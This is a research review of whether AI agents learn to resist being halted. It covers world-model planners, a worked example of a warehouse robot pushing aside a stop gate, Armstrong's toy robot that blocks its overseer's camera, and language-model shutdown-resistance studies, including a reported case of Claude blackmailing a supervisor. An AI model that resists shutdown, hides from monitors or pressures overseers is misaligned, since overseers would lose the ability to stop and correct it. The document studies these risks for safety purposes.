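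Baker and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether such habits carry over to new tasks. They gave hide-and-seek agents a new final layer and trained them to build a shelter around a cylinder. Although these agents had long practice at building forts, they learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch and finished with the same score. The hide-and-seek agents did learn faster on three of the other four tasks. Baker and colleagues think that the agents reused what they had learned about perceiving the world, but that their skills were hard to separate and reuse. This counts somewhat against the worry that an agent used to clearing ordinary obstacles would readily do the same to an unfamiliar off-switch, at least for networks trained this way.

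### Agents that had never met a person

The hiders' opponents learned from the same experience as the hiders, but people don't, and agents trained only with other agents can be badly prepared for them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why this matters more in cooperation than in competition. In their competitive example, a program takes the option that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, it takes the option worth 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, and gets 1 because the human doesn't.

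Carroll and colleagues compared ways of training agents to play Overcooked. Some agents learned by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. Another learned by playing with a network trained to imitate recordings of people playing together. The researchers then tested every agent with a second imitation network, trained on different recordings. The agents trained with one another did very well together but much worse with this simulated human. The agent trained with an imitation network did considerably better with the simulated human than they did.

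The pattern was similar but weaker with 60 real people, who each played five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The gap may have been smaller partly because real people adapted to the agents' odd habits, which the simulated human could not do.

The better agent had no special module for modelling people. Carroll and colleagues made the simulated human part of the game's rules, so the agent experienced the simulated human's choices as part of how the world behaves. Human data therefore gave the agent a better fit to human behaviour, which it could have without representing anyone as a person. Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the agent did better only because the simulated human was more erratic and so exposed it to more situations. They thought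 this unlikely but could not rule it out.

Agents trained without people were not more compliant with them. In a cooking game with a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would travel in a particular direction and kept colliding with people coming the other way until the person moved. If the person had been standing there to stop the agent, its ignorance of people would not have made it yield. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) reports a similar failure in an agent trained with a varied pool of artificial partners. When a person collected only tomatoes, the agent kept adding onions and ruined the soup.

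### Beating a program that is stronger than any human

A Go program can lose to a much weaker opponent because it lacks experience against that opponent. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, learned mainly by playing against itself. It searches possible continuations before each move. During training, it uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies, which is sensible when the opponent is a copy of itself.

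Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first adversary took 0.13 per cent as much computing power to train as KataGo and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules.

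Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones. The adversary won all 1,048 games when the protected KataGo played without search. It won 95.7 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Without the fixed rule, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games when it examined 10 million positions per move. Yet the adversary lost to human amateurs. People learned the ring strategy and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

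KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers retrained their adversary and won 65 per cent of games against a version trained this way, when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. After KataGo was trained further, another adversary, which used a larger ring, won 56 per cent of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Training on the attacks seems to have made the program harder to beat, but the program did not learn a general defence.

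This result is encouraging for overseers in one respect. The adversary gained its advantage by practising against a copy of KataGo that could not learn in return, and the people who run an AI system can usually do the same, searching in private for interference that the system handles badly. The advantage shrinks once the system trains on those interventions, much as the hiders learned to deal with ramps. However, KataGo kept trying to win until it blundered. A robot that blunders when someone interferes with it in an unfamiliar way may still be dangerous to people nearby, even if it is easy to defeat.

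Keeping people out of a system's observations would also prevent an overseer from misleading it through her behaviour. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) studied simulated bodies that compete in physical games. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, an adversary beat a trained player 86 per cent of the time by moving in ways that confused it, without physically getting in its way. When the researchers hid the adversary from the player's input, the player won 99 per cent of the time. But the blinded player did worse against an ordinary opponent, losing 78 per cent of its games, compared with 47 per cent when it could see. A system that cannot see its overseer would likewise be worse at handling what she ordinarily does, but to interfere with it she would have to act on the machine itself.

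## Planners that learn a model of the physical world

The hiders in OpenAI's hide-and-seek had played about 110 million games by the time they were locking away the seekers' ramps. A planner might need far less practice. If its world model predicts that some mechanism will halt it, it can compare that future with others and neutralize the mechanism before it has ever been stopped. The theorems on optimal agents assume this foresight by giving the agent a complete table of transitions, but a real planner has to learn that table, or some substitute, from data.

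The term "world model" is now used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. For this question, it matters whether the model predicts that the planner's own activity will end, and what it predicts after that. Dreamer and MuZero, two well-known DeepMind systems, differ on both points.

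### Dreamer's continuation flag

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of Dreamer that consists of three neural networks. A world model predicts the outcomes of possible actions, a critic estimates how much reward lies ahead, and an actor chooses the actions. Using the same settings throughout, this version beat specialized algorithms across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without recordings of human players.

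The world model compresses each image into a short code and keeps a memory of earlier codes and actions. From these it learns to predict the next code, the reward, and a continuation flag, which is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it has ended. It also learns to reconstruct the image from the code and the memory, which together must therefore hold much of what the camera recorded.

At every step, the software that runs the task records a flag for whether the run continues, which carries no information about people or switches. The network learns to predict this flag by logistic regression. Its loss at each step is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the recorded flag. Suppose one kind of gate ended 80 out of 100 runs that went through it. A network that put the chance of continuing at 0.5 would have an average loss of 0.69 per run. At 0.05 the average would be 0.64, and at 0.2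 it would be 0.50, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the prediction towards the true frequency.

Dreamer then practises inside the model. Starting from a moment in its recorded experience, it generates 16 steps of imagined codes, actions, rewards and flags, and the actor and critic learn from these sequences. If we leave out a refinement that mixes in the critic's estimates along the way, the return from step t is

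$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, c_t\, R_{t+1}$$

where c_t is the predicted flag and γ, the discount factor, is 0.997. At the last imagined step, the critic's estimate stands in for all the reward still to come. If c_t is 0, everything after step t drops out of the sum, whatever the model goes on to imagine.

A trained Dreamer samples each action from its actor without looking ahead, because it has already compared possible futures during training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this background planning and contrasts it with PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, which used its model to plan as it acted. If an unfamiliar switch came into view, a planner like PlaNet could run its model forward immediately, while Dreamer's actor could respond only as far as the new scene resembled ones it had practised on, at least until it had trained some more.

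### MuZero's search past the end

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level without being given the rules. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched possible continuations with a perfect simulator, which also identified when a game was over. MuZero instead searches with a learned model that turns the board into a hidden state and predicts how each hypothetical move changes that state. At each step, the model is trained to predict only the reward, the value, and the move that a search would recommend. The hidden state doesn't have to match the real board or contain enough information to redraw it.

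MuZero's model has no continuation flag to mark the end of a game. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network should keep predicting the same value when the search runs past the end. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examined such searches in Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row. Hidden states from beyond the end of a game decoded into blurry pictures of the board. The predicted values stayed accurate as long as the search didn't go too far past the end, so MuZero can still plan sensibly around an ending.

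In the warehouse, both designs would give a halted future a value of about zero, since no reward follows it. But they would learn different things about a gate that had never reduced their reward. Dreamer is trained to reconstruct its camera images, so if trolleys keep stopping at a gate in the background, its training somewhat favors codes that track the gate and the trolleys. MuZero's training doesn't favor tracking either of them until they help to predict its own reward, value or moves. A model like Dreamer's is therefore more likely to contain what a planner would need to predict its first halt.

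### A gate that has never stopped the robot

Suppose the warehouse robot earns 1 point for every step it spends carrying boxes down an aisle. The overseers have installed a gate five steps ahead to stop machines. If the robot drives through, there is a 0.8 probability that the gate halts it permanently after step 5. The robot could push the gate aside first, which takes three steps and earns nothing. It has never been through a gate like this, but its training recordings show automatic trolleys going through them, and four out of five halt.

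A planner that runs its model forward on the spot could proceed as follows:

1. The model encodes the current camera image, including the gate, as a starting state.
2. It predicts what happens if the robot drives on. There are five ordinary steps, and then the robot comes to rest as the trolleys did, with a 0.2 chance of continuing.
3. It predicts what happens if the robot pushes the gate aside. There are three steps without reward, and then an open aisle in which the episode continues.
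4. The planner adds up the predicted reward in each future and takes the first action of the better one.

Over 20 steps, pushing the gate aside yields 20 − 3 = 17 points, and driving on yields 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 8. Over 6 steps, pushing it aside yields 3 points and driving on yields 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.2. If p is the chance of a halt, k the number of steps it takes to remove the gate, and H the number of steps the planner counts, removal pays when

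$$p\,(H-5) > k$$

With p at 0.8 and k at 3, the planner removes the gate only if H is more than 8.75. It therefore drives into the gate if it looks eight steps ahead, but removes it if it looks nine.

As in the theorems, the cause of the halt makes no difference to the result. The planner also doesn't need to be very accurate. Over 20 steps, removing the gate is the better plan once the estimated chance of a halt exceeds 3/15, or 20 per cent, so the planner would still push the gate aside if its model gave the robot only a third of the trolleys' risk. The overseers can discourage removal by making it slower. With p at 0.8 and 20 steps to go, this planner would leave a gate in place if removing it took more than 12 steps.

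The example works only if the planner meets four conditions:

- Its data contain halts, or enough of the physics behind them to predict one.
- Its model covers its own hardware, so that what happened to the trolleys becomes a prediction about the robot.
- It looks far enough ahead for the lost reward to outweigh the cost of removal.
- It gives a halted future a lower value than one in which it carries on.

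### Halts in the data

A learner can't learn from being permanently shut down. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines the consequences for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is a model of how an extremely good learner would behave.

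"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" defines an agent's death as the point at which it stops receiving input. If an environment model gives the only two possible next inputs probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, the missing 0.8 is its estimate of the chance that the agent dies. The paper proves that an agent that maximizes value behaves exactly as if death were a state that it can never leave and in which it earns zero reward forever. It notes that such an agent "does not need to encode an explicit representation of death" to reason about it effectively.

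AIXI's estimate of this risk tends to fall because it only records histories that it survived. Suppose it starts with equal weight on a safe world and on one where every step has a 10 per cent chance of killing it. After it survives 20 steps, the weight on the dangerous world has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.11, and the estimated risk of the next step has fallen from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent, even if the true risk is 10 per cent. Martin and colleagues prove that, along the path AIXI takes, this estimate goes to zero in the long run, whatever the true risk.

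The training software, however, keeps running after an episode is halted and records a flag of 0, which is how Dreamer can learn about endings. A planner can also learn about them from recordings of other machines. To keep a planner from predicting what a switch does, an overseer would have to keep that switch, and anything that works in a similar way, out of both kinds of data.

Gaps in the data severely limit a planner. MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, the video game in which DQN never left the first room, against 4,753 for a human player. Searching ahead doesn't help when the model hasn't learned about the places where the reward is. The model's accuracy matters too. In Go, MuZero's learned model did as well as a perfect simulator even when the search ran for about a hundred times longer than in training. Across the Atari games, longer searches helped only slightly, and the gains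 levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues think this may be because the model was less accurate there. A warehouse with people, boxes and uneven floors is presumably harder to model than an Atari game.

Researchers could measure whether a model predicts a halt without letting a robot touch anything. They would train a model like Dreamer's on recordings in which gates stop trolleys but never the robot, then have it simulate the robot driving through a gate and read the predicted continuation flag. They would need to compare this result with at least two others, one for an identical gate that has visibly lost its power and one for a gate of a new shape that cuts the power in the same way. If the flag dropped at both working gates and stayed near 1 at the dead one, the model would have extended a physical rule to a case outside its data. If it dropped only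 at gates that looked like the old ones, the model would probably have learned to recognize the gates' appearance. Reading the flag tests the prediction separately from the action, because a model might predict a halt while its actor drives on.

### The planner's own hardware

A planner can predict perfectly what happens to trolleys without being able to predict what will happen to the robot. For that, its model must also predict that the planner's commands will have no effect once the robot's power is cut.

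AIXI is the clearest example of this gap because its definition places it outside its environment. It sends actions to the environment and receives observations and rewards, but nothing inside the environment computes those actions. No computer could run AIXI, so none of the computable worlds it considers can contain an exact copy of it. It can give some probability to an action being followed by no further observations or rewards, but for an action it has never tried, that probability depends heavily on its starting assumptions.

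Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. If it always stays, it never gets evidence about whether the jump would kill it, and its estimate of that risk can remain high forever. In their words, AIXI learns "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". An AIXI whose starting assumptions made the jump look harmless and rewarding would have no reason not to jump. The same applies to cutting the cable to its own computer. Martin and colleagues caution that real, computable agents may behave differently.

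Practical planners such as Dreamer resemble AIXI in that their world models receive actions as inputs from outside. When Dreamer imagines a future, its actor keeps supplying an action at every step, even after an imagined power cut, and the flag makes those later steps worthless. The model can still learn that commands stop moving the wheels when the power goes out, if its recordings include such events, and the robot needs no concept of itself to use this. OpenAI's robot hand, for example, adjusted to a locked joint through its memory, although its network had no description of its own body beyond what its inputs and training gave it.

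How well a planner can predict its own hardware depends on which parts show up in its training data. Suppose the planner runs on a server in an office and controls the robot by radio, and the overseer has one switch for the robot's motors and another for the server. The recordings may contain many stalled wheels and flat batteries, which look much like the motors being switched off. When the server goes down, there is no next image and no flag, and engineers may well throw the broken recording away. A planner trained on the remaining data could predict what the motor switch does, but it would have no basis for predicting the effect of the server switch and would predict that everything continues as normal.

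A planner's ignorance of the server could protect an overseer, but this is ignorance of wiring rather than of people. A planner could have a detailed model of the people in the warehouse and still have no data about the server, while one with no concept of people could learn about the server from a few recordings of crashes, if somebody kept them.

### Blocking a camera

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Orseau on interruptibility, proposed a thought experiment about a planner that blocks its overseer's view. In *A toy model of the control problem* (2015), a robot on a small grid can push six blocks into a hole. The programmer wants only one block in the hole, so a camera watches the bottom row, and a simple controller turns the robot off as soon as the camera registers a block in the hole.

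The robot can still get its reward of 1 after somebody turns it off, so it doesn't lose anything just by being off. But each block in the hole has only a 0.99 chance of producing the reward. With two blocks the chance is 0.9999, and with all six it is 0.999999999999. Each step carries a tiny penalty. If the penalties for the extra steps total less than about 0.01, the robot does slightly better by putting in all six blocks than by stopping at one. The controller is an obstacle only because it would turn the robot off after the first block.

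If the robot's model includes the controller's reaction, it can push one block in front of the camera, push the others into the hole, and then push in the block that was hiding them. The controller turns the robot off only after all the blocks are in the hole. The robot's model represents the controller as a single transition rule, under which the robot is turned off when a block is in the hole and the line of sight is clear. Armstrong concludes that the problem can arise whenever an agent models its environment in enough detail to include the mechanisms that control it.

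He later programmed a simplified version, which he describes in *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version*. The program uses the known rules to calculate the value of every action in every state, working back one step at a time. The number of steps it has worked back is effectively how far ahead the robot can plan.

| Steps of planning | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Moves at random |
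| 3 | Crashes itself quickly, to limit its losses |
| 6 | Puts one box in the hole, and the camera turns it off |
| 17 | Blocks the camera and puts two boxes in the hole |
| 20 | Blocks the camera and puts all the boxes in the hole |

With six steps of planning, the robot does exactly what the programmer wanted, and an observer could not tell from its behaviour what it will do with seventeen. The rules, the reward and the camera are the same in both cases. If an overseer tested such a planner and then gave it more computing time, the test would not reliably predict how the planner would treat the camera.

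Dreamer looks much further ahead than any of these robots. With its discount factor of 0.997, a reward 333 steps away counts for more than a third as much as an immediate one. In an endless version of the gate example, any planner with a discount factor above about 0.86 gets more discounted reward by removing the gate than by leaving it in place. At 0.997, this would be true even if removing the gate took 500 steps. Hafner and colleagues used the same discount factor across all their tasks, from Atari to Minecraft. A designer who copied it for a warehouse would also be choosing how hard the robot would work to get past an overseer.

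Armstrong gave his program the rules, so it does not show whether a planner could learn them from data. He notes that a Q-learning agent, which has no model, could learn to block the camera by trial and error. *DQN agent in toy control problem*, on the writer Gwern's website, sets up the task for such an agent. A companion page, *AI Risk Demos*, argues that there is no need to ask whether an AI "wants" to do wrong, because simple methods predictably lead to such solutions.

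Several readers suggested improvements to the set-up, such as having the controller also turn the robot off if anything blocks the camera's view. That would defeat this trick, and the planner would have to find another or settle for one block. Armstrong considers a cleverer controller that runs the robot's own program to predict what it will do. If the robot can likewise run the controller's program, each prediction depends on the other, and the two calculations generally never reach an answer. Once the robot can predict the controller, he writes, the controller can no longer predict the robot. An overseer whose reactions are too complicated for the robot to simulate would not have this problem, so here a model of the overseer would help the planner.

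### What a halt is worth

When Armstrong's robot plans three steps ahead, it crashes itself because each step carries a penalty, no reward is within reach, and being off gives it the smallest penalty. Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this for an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are always negative, the agent will take an action that is certain to kill it whenever one is available, but it will not take such an action if rewards are never negative.

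In the gate example, subtracting 2 from every reward the robot gets while it is running reverses the planner's choice. A working step now scores −1 and a step spent on removal scores −2. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change which plan is best, but here it does because a halted robot receives no rewards to subtract from. Over 20 steps, removing the gate now scores −6 − 17 = −23 and driving through scores −5 − 0.2 × 15 = −8, so the planner drives into the gate. If the designers also subtract 2 points for every step the robot spends halted, driving through falls to −32. Removal then scores 9 points higher, the same margin as under the original rewards.

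Dreamer's return formula assigns zero value to everything after an ending, so its designers determine how it treats being halted when they choose the scale of its rewards, even if they aren't thinking about shutdown. Martin and colleagues suggest deliberately giving an agent only negative rewards, so that it would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. This might stop it from becoming dangerously intelligent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. For example, a warehouse robot that did best by being halted might learn to do whatever made its overseers shut it down.

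Engineers could also try to make the planner indifferent to being stopped. When a person stops the robot, they could leave the flag at 1 and end the recording there. The critic would then estimate the reward that would normally have followed, so the stop would not lower the robot's estimated reward. This applies Orseau and Armstrong's treatment of overrides to endings, and it has the same weakness: it covers only the stops that engineers have labelled as human. The recording must also end at the right moment. If it continued while the robot stood in the aisle receiving no reward, the model would still learn that being stopped reduces reward.

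### Agents that learn only how to act

A designer might hope to avoid all this by training an agent that has no world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this doesn't work for agents with sufficiently broad abilities. They consider an agent that receives a goal, such as "reach the yard, then return to the bench", and acts to achieve it. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals it contains. If the agent achieves every goal up to depth n at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, somebody who observes only its choices can work out the probabilities that govern its environment. Where P is the true probability of a transition, the estimate is off by at most

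$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose a door sticks 30 per cent of the time. The observer asks the agent to show by its first action whether it will aim for the door to stick at most k times in the next 10 passes or more than k times. The chance of at most 2 is 38 per cent and the chance of at most 3 is 65 per cent, so a perfect agent will choose "more" when k is 2 and "at most" when k is 3. The observer can conclude from these choices that the door sticks in about 3 passes out of 10, even if nothing in the agent's design resembles a model.

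Suppose a gate in the warehouse stops the robot for a minute with a probability of 0.8 and then lets it go. If the robot succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent on goals up to depth 50, an observer can estimate this probability from its choices to within 0.09. An agent that is good at a wide range of long tasks in the warehouse must therefore have learned how often the gate stops it, whether or not it knows who installed the gate.

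The theorem has gaps that overseers might use. It does not require the agent to learn rare events. If the gate stopped the robot only 1 per cent of the time, the bound in the same case would be 0.02, so the agent's behaviour could be consistent with no risk at all. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent with goals only at the next step need not learn anything about the transition probabilities. This fits the gate example, in which a short horizon made the planner ignore the risk.

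For shutdown, the theorem's most important limitation is its assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. A one-minute stop satisfies this assumption, but a permanent shutdown does not, because the agent can't reach any other state from it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a capable agent must have learned which events would shut it down permanently. It also proves only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

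*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two other assumptions, that the agent acts without randomness and that it observes the full state of the world. The result still holds, with a looser bound, for agents that achieve their goals more than half as often as the best possible agent, though it still requires every state to be reachable from every other. Oddly, an optimal agent would have to know the transition probabilities even if every state looked the same to it. Cifuentes traces this to goals that refer to the real state of the world, which an agent can achieve without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent doesn't need to know the underlying world. In that case, the warehouse agent whose supervisor freezes it from behind a screen would need to know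 how its own observations behave, including how often its moves stop working, but it wouldn't need to know anything about the supervisor.

Richens and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 possible actions. Their agents learned from random exploration and failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals.

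An overseer could use the same method to estimate whether an agent has learned that the gate stops it. She would offer the agent suitable bets about what happens at the gate, and would not need access to its internal activity. The check would work best on a generally capable agent and on stops that are frequent and temporary. For the switch she means to use only once, she would need something like the flag experiment, or would have to consider what the agent could have learned about the switch from its data.

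## Language models and attempts to withhold knowledge of people

A large language model is a network that learns to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing, including manuals for emergency stops, novels about computers that refuse to be turned off, and arguments about whether real ones would. An agent built on such a model may therefore resist a shutdown the first time one threatens its task, without having learned from earlier losses. Since 2025, several groups have tested how often this happens.

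### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which tests AI agents for dangerous behaviour, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad's review of the study, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

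An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate at which models resisted shutdown to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority even if it interfered with the current task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction put shutdown above every other instruction.

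Thorstad doesn't find the high rates surprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task and had given them no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also points out that this was one study of one harmless task, and that the problem lies largely with one model, Grok 4. But this last point holds only for the versions with an instruction. Without one, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, and an overseer may not think to write the instruction in advance.

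A team at Google DeepMind rebuilt the test and ran it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem straight away. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, gives the results, each from 1,000 runs.

| What the model was told | Complied |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no advance warning of a shutdown) | 7% |
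| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Solve the problems (shutdown comes only after the task is finished) | 100% |

In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs.

The DeepMind team concludes that the models resisted because their instructions conflicted, and that the results can be explained without a drive to survive. The team doesn't rule out a mild preference for staying on. In its version of the test, Palisade's clarified instructions were less effective than the team's, so small changes in wording matter a great deal.

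A commenter beneath the write-up argues that "ambiguity" is the wrong explanation. The commenter thinks the model, like Omohundro's chess robot, works out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing, and that a clear instruction merely outweighs that conclusion. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that reasoning about this one task is enough to explain the results, without any general tendency to seek self-preservation. Even this narrower reading is a problem for the ignorance argument, because an agent can work out that a message will end its task, and avoid the shutdown, without any idea who sent the message.

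Palisade Research's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, describes an experiment in which a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room that contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to keep the robot running in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 simulated ones. With only 10 trials, the true rate for the real robot could plausibly be between about 7 and 65 per cent. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it in simulation. The language model could read the button's label, whereas Riedl and Harrison's gridworld agent had to lose reward many times before it learned to disable its operator's button.

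### Stopping a recorded agent

Each of these tests uses one invented scenario, which a model may recognize as a test. In 33 per cent of the runs where Gemini didn't comply in the DeepMind experiment, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. There were fewer failures when Gemini was warned in advance, but 89 per cent of them included this possibility.

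In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues instead use existing recordings of coding agents at work. They cut a recording off at a random point, insert a request to stop, and see how a model continues. They tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three collections, with six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. Each request carried a digital signature, and the model could ask for a check that it came from the trusted operator.

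Most models nearly always stopped. The overall failure rate was 0.8 per cent on software repairs, 3.6 per cent on command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 per cent on sessions with real developers. Biyani and colleagues also ran a version without signatures, and another in which they planted a stop request inside a file the agent was reading. The agent should ignore that planted request. The differences were largest on Terminal-Bench 2.

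| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

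Without signatures, a model that stops readily for its operator tends to stop for anybody. A program can check a signature without any concept of a person, so designers could give the same check to a system that knew nothing about people. The system would still need a reason to stop once the check succeeded. In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the signature was genuine. The models' stated reasons for continuing included doubts about the request, the priority of the task, and the wish to finish nearly completed work.

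Biyani and colleagues note that their method can't detect an agent that prevents the request from being sent, and that it tests only goals given in the agent's instructions. The method also blocked the agents' commands, so it measured whether a model would continue its work, not whether it would tamper with a switch.

### Why a language model is a poor test of ignorance

All these agents knew a great deal about people, and at least three explanations fit their behavior. A model might resist shutdown because it would leave the task unfinished. It might be imitating the many machines in human writing that refuse to be turned off. Or it might be using what it knows about people, for example by guessing that whoever set the puzzle wants it solved.

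In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A system that knew nothing about marriage or embarrassment could not have come up with this threat. In the maths problems, by contrast, the model only needed to know that the next request would end its work.

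The evidence for role-play is stronger than one might expect. University of California researchers found that models acted to keep other models from being shut down. They suggested that the models may be reproducing the human instinct to protect loved ones and even strangers (Fortune, 2026).

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) directly tested how training text influences a model. They trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only how much the training text discussed AI. They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice between an action overseers would want and one that would help an AI with goals of its own, for example by avoiding shutdown.

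On questions drawn from articles, the model trained on ordinary text picked the second kind of action 45 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for a model trained without most of the text about AI. On questions drawn from textbooks, the rates were 40 and 22 per cent. Some of a model's apparent preference for staying on therefore comes from text about AI. The filter left nearly everything else about people in place, so the experiment can't show what a model trained without human data would do. The models also chose between written options, which is very different from acting against an off switch.

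A cleaner comparison would need three networks with the same size and amount of training but different training data. One would learn from ordinary human data, another from the same data with everything about AI or shutdown removed, and a third from material with no people in it, such as generated puzzles and simulated physics. All three would then learn the same task, in which something can halt them.

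The experimenters could not announce the halt in a sentence, because the third network couldn't read it. They could instead use a light that comes on before the machine stops. They would also have to match the networks' performance on the uninterrupted task, since a weak agent may leave a switch alone only because it can't work out what to do about it. They would also need probes to check that the third network hadn't formed some representation of people anyway.

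If the network without human data acted against the halt as often as the others, that kind of resistance would not require knowledge of people. If only the network that had read about AI did so, role-play would be the more likely cause. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so the experiment would be expensive but feasible.

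### Filtering a topic out of the training data

Training a network without human data raises the question of whether designers can keep a topic out of a model at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough public test, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build a language model that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons, using harmless but related facts as a stand-in for that knowledge.

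The researchers drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 specialist documents and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. Their stronger filter dropped every flagged document, 8.4 per cent of the main training text. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the final stage of training to a classifier, which kept those that were only general biology. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance on the withheld topic. Their scores on unrelated knowledge did not drop noticeably.

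O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on the specialist documents, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). The filtered models resisted this far better than models given ordinary training and then a safeguard. Developers' usual safeguards fail within several hundred steps. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text also quickly undid the added safeguards, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

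O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a very large amount of training, at about one token for every 1,800 in the original run. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be finding good documents, since the specialist collection and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filter gave no protection when the information came from outside the model. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, each easy to answer from a particular paper's abstract. Given the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a network's internal activity on a chosen topic, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both supplied the abstract and trained the model further.

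Withholding knowledge of people would be harder in each of these respects. Specialist virology appears in a small share of documents, but nearly everything people write contains traces of them. Documents about people are also free. Continuous speech produces roughly 12,000 tokens an hour, so a hundred robots listening around the clock could collect 300 million tokens in about ten days, though someone would still have to train a model on the recordings. A robot that works near its overseer also sees her every day, which is similar to giving the model the abstract.

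O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works for every kind of harm. They suspect it can remove precise facts that come from a few documents, but not general tendencies, which don't depend on precise knowledge. Other researchers who filtered toxic text out of training data found that their models sometimes became easier to provoke into bad behaviour. Resistance to shutdown looks more like a general tendency, so filtering may not prevent it.

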